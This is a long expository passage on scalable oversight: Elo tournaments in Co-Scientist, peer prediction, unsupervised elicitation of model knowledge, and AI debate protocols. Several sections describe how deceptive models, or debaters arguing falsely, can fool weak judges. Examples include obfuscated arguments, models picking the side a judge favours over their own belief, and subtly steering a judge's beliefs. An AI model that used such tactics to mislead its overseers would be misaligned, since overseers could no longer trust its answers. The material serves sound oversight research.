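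*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google research system that relies on rankings like these. Co-Scientist is a set of AI agents built on the Gemini 2.0 models. After a scientist gives it a research goal, some agents propose hypotheses, others review them with the help of web searches, and a ranking agent runs a tournament between them. Every new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200, which changes as it wins and loses matches. The ranking agent compares highly rated hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns, and compares the others in a single turn. Another agent summarises why hypotheses won or lost, and the system adds this summary to the agents' instructions for the next round.

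Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses that Co-Scientist produced late in a run had higher Elo ratings than the early ones. Gottweis and colleagues take this to show that quality improves with more computing time. But the ratings reflect only the ranking agent's judgments, and Co-Scientist wrote the later hypotheses with feedback from earlier matches. Some of the increase may therefore come from matching the ranking agent's criteria, and the ratings cannot distinguish this from real improvement. The paper warns that Elo is an automatic evaluation with no independent ground truth.

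The researchers therefore tested the ratings against the answer key for GPQA diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal, sorted its answers into bands of 50 rating points, and counted how many in each band were correct. They also had Gemini 2.0 answer every question 32 times by itself to measure how hard the questions in each band were, in case the top bands held easier ones. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer to a question was right 78.4% of the time.

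This is good evidence that the ranking agent can recognise better answers to exam questions. However, a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, while a list of hypotheses about leukaemia might not contain a correct one.

For those, the researchers ran laboratory tests. Oncologists chose five drugs from thirty of Co-Scientist's top-ranked proposals for treating acute myeloid leukaemia with existing medicines, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against the disease, and one of the three they tested inhibited the cells. All eight drugs had ranked highly and passed an expert's review, yet four had little or no effect on the cells tested. This is a respectable record for choosing what to test, since most drugs picked at random would presumably do nothing, but nobody could have told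 from the tournament which four would work.

A smaller experiment shows how much an outside check can add. Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist's reviewing agent rate the novelty of ideas from recently published papers, which were therefore no longer new. Without web search, the agent could not discover by reasoning alone that the ideas were already in print, and it gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10. With search, the average fell to 2.38.

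*CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a later system for biological research that separates ranking hypotheses from testing them. A language model compares hypotheses in pairs, and the resulting Elo ratings determine only which four from each round the system tests first. The system then tests their predictions against patient data and separately reports any effect that runs in the direction opposite to the one predicted. A mistaken rating can therefore waste a test, but it can't cause a false hypothesis to be accepted.

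### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

A ranking depends on the judge's taste. Economists and computer scientists have devised a method called peer prediction, in which the judge never has to decide which answer is better. It grew out of crowdsourcing, where an organiser may have thousands of answers from paid strangers and no way to check them. The method rewards people for giving answers that match, or help to predict, other people's answers more often than chance would explain.

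Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's reward is

log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer).

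If reading the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the estimate falls from 20% to 10%, the reward is about −0.7. Because of the subtraction, empty agreement earns little. Two models that reply "it depends" to everything will always match, but the expert would have expected that anyway.

A theorem about the method shows that if all the models share the same background beliefs about how answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by being dishonest while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for models with different background beliefs. It shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough models and experts drawn from the same population. In both theorems, honesty means reporting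 what one believes, so if every model believes that the cable failed, peer prediction rewards them all for saying so, whether or not it did.

Peer prediction nevertheless performed well in experiments. The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size) to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it with peer prediction, using an expert with 0.135 billion parameters, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training with rewards from an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In separate tests of detecting deception, AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times.

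A weak expert may do better because it has to rely on the answers it is given. A strong one can largely work out the answer by itself, so an honest answer from another model adds little information. In one comparison, peer prediction scores correlated with the correctness of individual answers at 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters and at −0.16 when it had 7 billion. A developer without any labels would not know that the larger expert was the wrong choice. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing experts on a small set of tasks with known answers, which means still relying a little on an outside standard.

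The results also varied by subject. Across areas of mathematics, average peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models tended to score better in areas where they were less accurate. The researchers suspect that models have more similar background beliefs in science and mathematics, and the researchers' theorems require such similarity. If so, the method works best in subjects where answer keys are easiest to find.

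### Two judges who are right 80% of the time

Agreement has a limit that better judges cannot remove. Suppose two judges answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Each judge is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 68% of the questions: both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

Now suppose that each judge is right only 20% of the time. Both are right on 4% of the questions and both are wrong on 64%, so they again agree on 68%. In either case, both judges say yes to 34% of the questions, both say no to 34%, and they disagree on the remaining 32%. Someone who saw every answer but had no answer key could not tell whether the judges were right 80% of the time or 20%.

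Peer prediction cannot distinguish the two pairs either. An expert who knows these percentages starts by giving each possible answer from the other judge a 50% chance, then revises the chances to 68% and 32% after reading the first judge's answer. The average reward is 0.066 for both pairs. More generally, if every model in a group swapped its "yes" and "no" answers, and the expert knew this, their answers would predict one another exactly as well as before.

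A third judge helps more than one might expect. Suppose three judges are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, again independently. The first and second agree on 74% of the questions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. From these figures alone we can work out how far each judge is from guessing. If *p* is the first judge's accuracy, then

(*p* − 0.5)² = (0.74 − 0.5) × (0.58 − 0.5) / (2 × (0.56 − 0.5)) = 0.16.

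So *p* differs from 0.5 by 0.4, and the first judge is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% or 20% for the second judge and 60% or 40% for the third. Since every pair agrees more than half the time, the judges are either all better than chance or all worse.

Comparing answers then leaves one yes-or-no question open, and only an outside assumption can settle it. The usual assumption is that most judges are better than chance. This is often reasonable for human witnesses or competent models, but it does not come from comparing their answers. The calculation also assumes that the judges make mistakes independently, and models that tend to make the same mistakes will agree more often than their accuracy justifies.

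A very small answer key can replace the assumption. A judge who is right 80% of the time has a 94% chance of getting at least three out of five known questions right, while one who is right 20% of the time has a 6% chance. Five known answers could show whether to accept or reverse the judges' answers to hundreds of other questions, provided the judges are about as reliable on the five as on the rest. That condition is hard to meet when the other questions are too difficult for anyone to check.

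Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied how many of four models were deceptive. Peer prediction penalised deception when one model was deceptive, but rewarded it over honesty when two or three were. A much smaller expert, however, still favoured honest answers when half the models were deceptive, and gave mixed results when three of the four were. Results with real language models can differ from the arithmetic because the expert does not treat answers as meaningless code. It has learned which answers usually go together from human writing, a source outside the group.

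### Looking for truth inside one model

Researchers have also tried comparing a single model's answers with one another. A model may have learned more of the truth from its training data than its answers show. True answers must be consistent with one another, so searching for a consistent set of answers might reveal what the model has learned.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced an early method called contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as "Is a whale a mammal?" and gives the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Without using any correct answers, it then learns a rule that turns the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text, into a probability that each version is true. The rule has to be consistent, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, and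 confident, so one should be close to 1 and the other close to 0.

The method has the same limitation as the two judges. A rule that swaps true and false on every question gives answers that are just as consistent and confident. Later researchers who tested the method scored the rule both ways and reported the better result, which means they used the answer key to decide which side meant "true".

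In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that arbitrary features, and not only knowledge, can satisfy the method's requirements. For example, a rule that chooses "Yes" whenever a question mentions an animal and "No" whenever it doesn't would be perfectly consistent and confident, but it would have nothing to do with truth. In their experiments, unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. The researchers expected later methods to have similar trouble, for instance in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

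*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case so far for this kind of search. Its method, internal coherence maximization, labels a set of statements as true or false and scores the set as a whole. The score adds up how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others, which the paper calls mutual predictability, and subtracts a penalty for every contradiction, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight. It adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves.

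They give a small example with four statements. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The third says that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth says the reverse. Labelling the pro-honesty and pro-correct-code statements true gives a high score, because a model given one of those labels can predict the other. The opposite labelling is also consistent, but the model assigns it a lower probability, since people rarely write that lying is harmless. Here the model's training on human text takes the place of the assumption that most judges are better than chance.

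The researchers compared the results of using the model's own labels with the results of using labels from people or an answer key.

| Task | With the model's own labels | With outside labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |
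| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) |

People who tried the blog task were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been poor training data for the ability the method recovered. Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they removed the correct labels from their files and reran the method. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code.

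They also designed a task to make the method fail. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and asked a model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. The model had a general concept of a good poem but nothing to indicate this particular preference, and making its labels more consistent could not have revealed it.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain where the successes come from. It argues that this method and debate are both ways of making a model's behaviour more coherent, where coherence means how likely the model's answers are when taken together. The process uses no labels, but the paper counts the training as a whole as semi-supervised because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Many of the people who wrote that text had measured something, looked something up or been corrected by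 somebody who had. The method can work without new labels partly because the model has learned from the results of those checks.

### When something else fits better than the truth

Later tests make the results look less remarkable. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tried much simpler methods on the same tasks. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. The randomly labelled examples could not have taught the model which answers were right. They probably showed it what kind of task it was doing, which suggests that these tests were fairly easy to do well on without an answer key.

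One of the datasets may also have given answers away. In the test of common misconceptions, the method's consistency rule required certain answers to the same question to have the same label. The researchers had grouped those answers by whether they were true, so the rule contained some information about the correct labels. If a model recognised one answer as obviously false, the rule could force it to label the others in that group false too, including ones it was unsure about.

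Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original method. When they used it to choose the more helpful reply, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, which is worse than guessing. Only somebody with an answer key would have had a reason to stop the search at its peak.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later ran harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using data in which something else might stand out more than truth. In one test, they asked models to sort political statements that a fact-checking website had assessed, either by accuracy or by political leaning. Most methods found political leaning whichever one the researchers asked for, so they did well on leaning but badly on accuracy. In another test, the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions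 to a maths problem, chosen at random, and performance fell.

Two other changes made the tests more realistic. Some tests used training examples that were nearly all of one kind, as when someone searches mostly harmless code for a rare attack. Others mixed maths problems with political value judgements, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the value judgements. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several methods, or adding some easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

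By contrast, searching for consistency works well for recovering a person's point of view, or in Nietzsche's terms, a perspective. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used it to infer the opinions and preferences of many different personas. Predictions based on the inferred labels were right 71.7%, 81.9% and 78.7% of the time on three tests, compared with 71.2%, 81.0% and 79.2% for predictions based on the correct labels. Predictions were worse when based on labels that were equally accurate but less coherent. People with opposing opinions can each be consistent, so a method that recovers each person's outlook cannot also show which of them is right.

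Any such method would struggle most with a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that these techniques may fail where human beliefs are consistent, prominent and wrong. A model trained only on astronomy written before Kepler would probably have labelled "the planets move in circles" as true, and that label would probably have fitted well with all its others.

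## How an exchange of arguments could favour the true answer

It is fairly easy to keep a false answer consistent with a handful of other answers, but harder to keep it consistent with every detail a well-informed opponent might ask about. Debate relies on this difference by making a model defend its answer against another model that gains by finding a mistake in it.

### The rules

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the two debaters may give the same answer. When they reach a fixed limit on statements, the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters can be two copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as the program AlphaZero did at Go. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without running a debate.

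Irving and colleagues hope that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the model should learn that true answers win. In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali is warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. But if each debater always makes its strongest reply, this one line of argument is evidence about all the lines they could have followed. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

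Whether lying is harder depends on the debaters and the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded the opinions of four models on 145 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, then had them debate both sides with a weaker model as judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But another model, comparing their arguments in pairs, rated the ones that went against their beliefs more highly, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards well-made arguments could therefore favour the insincere side. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment tested the effect of sincerity, not of truth.

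### A disagreement over eight numbers

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked for the sum of 14, 3, 8, 21, 6, 17, 9 and 12. Both can see the whole list, but the judge has time to look up only one number. Alice says the sum is 90, which is right, and Bob says 95. Each must now give a total for each half of the list. They then do the same for whichever half they disagree about, and so on.

| Numbers in dispute | Alice's totals | Bob's totals |
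| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight | 46 + 44 = 90 | 46 + 49 = 95 |
| The last four (6, 17, 9, 12) | 23 + 21 = 44 | 28 + 21 = 49 |
| The first two of those (6, 17) | 6 + 17 = 23 | 6 + 22 = 28 |

After three splits, they disagree only about whether the sixth number is 17 or 22. The judge looks it up, finds 17, and Alice wins.

Lying differently would not have helped Bob. If his totals for the two halves did not add up to his overall total, the judge would notice. If he had spread the extra 5 over both halves, both would contain a mistake, and the debate could have followed either. With a list of a million numbers, the debaters would need only twenty splits, and the judge would still check just one number. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle how many primes there are below a very large number. The debaters halve the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge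 tests whether it is prime.

The method depends on Bob having to commit himself at each step. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues had two programs each reveal three pixels to a judge who could not see the rest. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could win by making the judge choose any wrong digit.

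### What ideal debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues also proved the much more general result that, with ideal play, debate can decide any problem in PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. For example, a computer could count the primes below an enormous number by testing one number at a time and storing only the count so far. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would need little memory.

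A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to work out. If a model proposes an answer, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. An opponent extends this further. Alice now wins only if she has a statement that survives every reply Bob could make, and each further exchange adds another layer:

there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a statement by Alice such that ... the judge agrees with her.

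Computer scientists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can take this form, with a manageable number of layers and a quick calculation at the end. The judge only has to do that calculation.

"Ideal play" assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning reply, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. The result shows that a judge's weakness need not limit what debate can settle, but it does not guarantee that a trained model will find the winning replies.

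### When the judge runs out of patience

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debates before a judge who can take in only limited information. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Each debater reveals one feature per round. The judge can verify any one feature, which is enough to deter lies, so the debaters can mislead only by choosing which true features to reveal. If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the true answer wins, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on even one more feature, the judge's final belief may be as wrong as possible.

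Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose an aircraft is safe only if all six of its systems work, and the debate has five rounds. The honest debater can show that five of them work, while the opponent raises irrelevant facts. The sixth remains unproven, so a judge who began by giving each system an even chance of working will end by giving the aircraft an even chance of being safe.

Other debates are unstable. If the question is whether an odd number of committee members voted yes, the last unknown vote can always reverse the answer. A judge who expects nearly everyone to vote no will confidently switch answers each time a debater reveals another yes. A dishonest debater can also stall, for example by mentioning a side effect that seems to rule out a drug, so that the honest debater has to spend a round explaining that a routine test prevents it.

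Debate works better when pieces of evidence are independent, as they roughly are when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each argument then changes the odds by a fixed factor. Suppose the odds start even, the arguments on one side multiply them by 4, 3 and 2, and the arguments on the other divide them by 4 and 1.5. Someone who heard every argument would reach odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If both debaters start with their strongest arguments, the judge's estimate is 50% after one round, 67% after two and 80% after three.

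Kovařík and Carey also suggest a warning sign that people can check for without knowing the right answer. If changing who speaks last greatly changes the result, the debate is probably not favouring the true answer. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker when the debaters took turns.

The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model does not consider why a debater chose one feature over another. A more suspicious judge could learn something from how easily each side finds its evidence. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage tends to go with higher or lower productivity. One knows of 32 past cases that support her side and the other knows of 8, but the politician has time to check only four from each, which both can easily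 supply. So the politician announces an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit.

A more systematic politician could put every possible set of four cases in a random order, announce the order, and choose whichever economist submits the higher-ranked set. The first economist has 35,960 sets to choose from and the second has 70, so the first would win about 99.8% of the time. This works because the politician can check that each case is real. If the economists could invent cases, the first would no longer have more sets to choose from.

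### Flaws that nobody can find

In the list example, Alice always knew which half to dispute, but Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that an honest debater often does not. They ran debates between people about physics problems, with judges who knew less physics, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a new trick. For example, some debaters used vague words and decided later what they had meant. In response, the researchers added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know what has happened since, so it cannot adjust its meaning to fit later arguments. With human debaters, a teammate can take the copy's place.

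They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a flaw that neither debater can practicably find. Their example is RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not find its factors. A dishonest debater who says that it has no prime factors can pick a number X and claim that there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. If the debate continues into smaller and smaller ranges, it will almost certainly end at one that contains no factor, and the judge will side with the dishonest debater.

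Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain why failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments were harder to expose. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a related claim that would support the false answer and has about an even chance of being true. The debater then asserts both the claim and the step from the claim to the answer. One of the two must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater can then split each part in the same way. In a purely logical version, ten repetitions produce 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks ten at random has less than a 1% chance of finding it.

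Honest arguments can look the same, because a true conclusion may also need a long chain of steps, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. In both cases, one debater trusts a complicated argument, the other does not, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side.

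The PSPACE result avoids this problem only because its debaters have unlimited computing power and could factor the number. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) considers more realistic debaters, whose computing power is limited. They must write out the whole argument, and the judge checks a small part of it. The debater with the correct answer then earns a higher reward. However, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a version of the argument that a human could judge may be far too long to write out, even if the model's own reasoning was short.

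### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the second debater an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims as before. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find a false one and only has to say how likely they are to be true. The debate has six steps:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
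2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
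5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with it, for larger rewards each time.
6. In the last round, a human answers a question simple enough to judge directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that answer.

Suppose that Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to pick one to challenge, and would probably have picked a true one and lost. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. This gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the original claim no chance. Alice can gain much only by choosing a subclaim whose probability Bob has badly misjudged, but he is off by just one percentage point on all but the false one, which she can't identify.

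Unfortunately, Bob could say the same thing if all 100 subclaims were true and the conclusion needed every one of them. Alice would be right, but again she could catch him in an error of only one percentage point. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that can survive some mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

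P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

For example, suppose 60 of 90 studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most of the studies support it. At least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, would have to be flawed to overturn it. Bob can deny the conclusion only if he gives those 60 studies, on average, at least a 25% chance of being flawed, which leaves a large error for Alice to expose. Here ρ is 4. If the conclusion needed all 60 studies to be sound, ρ would be 60, and Bob could deny it by giving each study less than a 2% chance of being flawed.

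Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can expect a positive reward if she has a stable argument and knows the answers to its subclaims. This holds however much computing power the estimator has. If the prover is dishonest, some estimator with somewhat more computing power than hers can keep her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable. The first version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which they corrected in July 2026.

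But an honest debater whose only argument is delicate loses, because the protocol cannot distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Most mathematical proofs are delicate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those instead. The procedure that constructs Bob in the theorem's proof also needs the true answers, so nobody could run it, and developers would have to hope that training produces a similar Bob. The computation Bob needs in the proof grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a step, so comparing 90 studies at once would be infeasible.

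### Objecting to a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a later, simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. The debaters have agreed in advance how to combine these answers, for instance by majority vote, and Alice loses at once if the result does not support her claim. Bob wins if he shows that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that too few mistakes would overturn its conclusion. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one until they reach a question that a human can judge.

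If Alice says that 60 of the 90 studies are sound and support the drug, and her conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least 15 of the 60. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those at random. But if she says that 50 out of 99 studies support the drug, a single flawed study would reverse the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he is entitled to object. He does not need to know which studies are flawed in either case.

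For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob can calculate a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to ρ. From the same calculation, he learns how often to pick each subclaim. He then has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a false answer at each level, or 1/ρᵈ over *d* levels. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, he catches a false claim at least once in 64 debates on average, and about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching it.

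This guarantee covers every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob does not need to tailor his play to Alice's. This should make training more stable. The paper also proves that no protocol that can use human judgment only by asking questions could do substantially better on such arguments.

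These results assume that the human judge answers the final question correctly. If all 60 studies relied on the same faulty blood test and the judge does not know about the fault, the judge will approve whichever study Bob picks, and Alice will win with a false conclusion. The protocol also requires Alice to find an argument that is not too sensitive and to know the answer to every part of it. Nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments.

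### Debaters who cannot change sides

The knower in Nietzsche's *Genealogy* III 12 can take up a leaning and put it down again. A debater in the original game chooses its own answer, so it need not defend a lie, but it loses if it later changes that answer. If Alice responds to an objection to Alaska by proposing Hawaii, Irving and colleagues say that Bob should win, even though Hawaii might be the best choice. They admit that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but reply that a fully trained Alice would have started with her best answer.

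Letting models choose which answer to defend does not guarantee that they will defend the one they believe. When Carro and colleagues described the judge's character to the models and let them choose a side, the models tended to pick the one the judge would like over the one they believed.

Debate also rewards winning, which Nietzsche's knower does not need. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest. But a developer has no independent way to recognise honesty, so the two might learn to agree on the same lie. Competition discourages this, but it also gives each debater a reason to say whatever will move the judge. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) compares this kind of debate to what economists call cheap talk. If statements carry no penalty and opposed debaters care only about persuading the judge, they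 can settle into a pattern where the judge does no better than by ignoring them.

Debate uses something like Anderson's internal reasons. Bob lost the argument about the list because he had himself said that two numbers added up to 28 and that the first was 6, which committed him to 22 for the other. But he does not have to accept that he was wrong, because only the judge's opinion counts.

In debate, the judge has to put the differences between perspectives to use. The protocols make this task very small so that a weak judge can do it. In the list example, the judge did a few additions and looked up one number. That was enough for a correct verdict, but the judge learned little else about the list, whereas Nietzsche's knower is supposed to end up with a more complete concept of the matter.

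Even a debater with the right answer has some control over what else the judge comes to believe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a formal debate in which one side reports a series of probabilities. That debater can convey information about an unrelated matter by altering each report too little for the judge to reject it. The total amount of information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In an ordinary debate, a model that correctly argues that a bridge is safe could keep choosing true examples that flatter one construction company. The judge would be right about the bridge but might still think too highly of the company.

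## What the judge must check outside the debate

In the debate over eight numbers, Alice wrote 17 for the sixth number and Bob wrote 22. The judge looked it up, found 17, and decided for Alice. If the judge could not look anything up, she would have only their two claims to judge by.

A second list is the same as the first except that its sixth number is 22. Its sum is 95, so everything Bob wrote is correct and Alice is wrong. If both debaters write what they wrote before, the judge reads the same transcript and has to give the same verdict, so she will be wrong about one of the two lists.

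### Why a transcript is not enough

More rounds or cleverer rules would not help the judge. Take any yes-or-no question whose answer depends on an input, such as a list, that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. The debaters take turns writing messages, which are limited in number and length, and each can read all the earlier ones. At the end, the judge applies a rule to the transcript. The rule can be as subtle as she likes, but it cannot use the input or any other outside source.

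1. Start just before the last message. If the debater about to write has any message that would make the judge's rule favour her, she can win. Otherwise her opponent is certain to win.
2. Go back one message. The debater whose turn it is can win if at least one of her possible messages leads to a position from which she can win. Otherwise her opponent can win.
3. Repeat this until the start of the debate. One of the two debaters must have a winning strategy, a way to win whatever the other does.
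4. Neither the possible messages nor the judge's rule depends on the input, so this calculation gives the same result for every input. The same debater has the winning strategy whether the true answer is yes or no.

If the debater who can always win is the one arguing for "yes", ideal debaters will produce the verdict "yes" for every input. These verdicts are all correct only if the right answer is always yes. Letting the judge sometimes toss a coin doesn't help, because the best chance of winning that each debater can guarantee is still the same for every input.

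*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) establishes a stronger result. If the true answer depends on every part of the input, the judge's rule must depend on every part too. Anyone who knows the rule can work out the answer by going back through the debaters' choices as above, so a part of the input that the rule ignores cannot affect the answer. A judge who could look up any number except the sixth would therefore still fail on the two lists.

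A judge can still settle a mathematical question by reading. If the question is whether 221 is prime, it includes the input, which is the number 221. When Bob writes that 221 is 13 × 17, she can multiply to check. The judge in the proof doesn't have the input, as if she had to decide whether a number is prime without being told the number. But a question about the colour of a traffic light doesn't include the colour either, and for most facts about the world the judge needs another way to check them.

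### How little contact is enough

The judge may need to read very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the amount by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (binary digits) that a judge must read to decide a question correctly when the honest debater plays perfectly. The bits can come from the input or the transcript, and the judge can choose each one based on those she has already read. The transcript can be any length, since only the bits she reads count.

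Suppose a circuit of *s* gates, each of which combines two bits into one, could work out the answer. Alice, who says the answer is no, writes down the output of every gate. Bob then points to one gate. He wins if its output doesn't follow from its two inputs, or if it is the final gate and Alice wrote yes for it.

The judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for the gate's output and two inputs. So she needs at most

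log₂ *s* + 3

bits, or 23 for a circuit of about a million gates. If Alice is right and writes the true values, Bob has nothing to point to. If she is wrong, at least one gate must be faulty, because otherwise the final output would be the true answer, yes.

In many of these debates the judge never looks at the original input, because Bob points to a gate deep inside the circuit. This is consistent with the proof about transcripts, because Alice knew that Bob could have sent the judge to any part of the input. If she had misreported one input bit and kept everything else consistent with it, he would have pointed to a gate that uses that bit. The judge must be able to look up any bit of the input, though she looks up at most two in any one debate.

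For circuits with few layers, another method can reduce how much the judge has to read. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which of a gate's inputs to follow, much as Alice and Bob halved the list, until they reach a single input bit. The judge reads one choice per layer and then that bit.

If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must also read at least about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 for a million-bit input. A judge who reads ℓ bits can make her first reading in only one place, her second in at most two, her third in at most four, and so on, for a total of fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. Those places must include all *n* bits of the input. A judge who reads at random and accepts being wrong a third of the time still needs to read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

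The paper's main theorem is that judges who read a number of bits proportional to log *n* can decide exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE/poly. This class contains the PSPACE problems, which ideal debaters can settle, and any others that become solvable when the computer is given a modest table of hints for each input length. To show that so few bits suffice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an ordinary debate in which the judge reads everything and does a quick calculation. They then have Alice write out the judge's calculation as well, and Bob point to a mistake in it. Such a judge can't decide problems outside the class, because reading so few bits limits her to a modest number of places in all. The debaters can therefore leave out any round she would never read, and the table of hints can contain her whole procedure.

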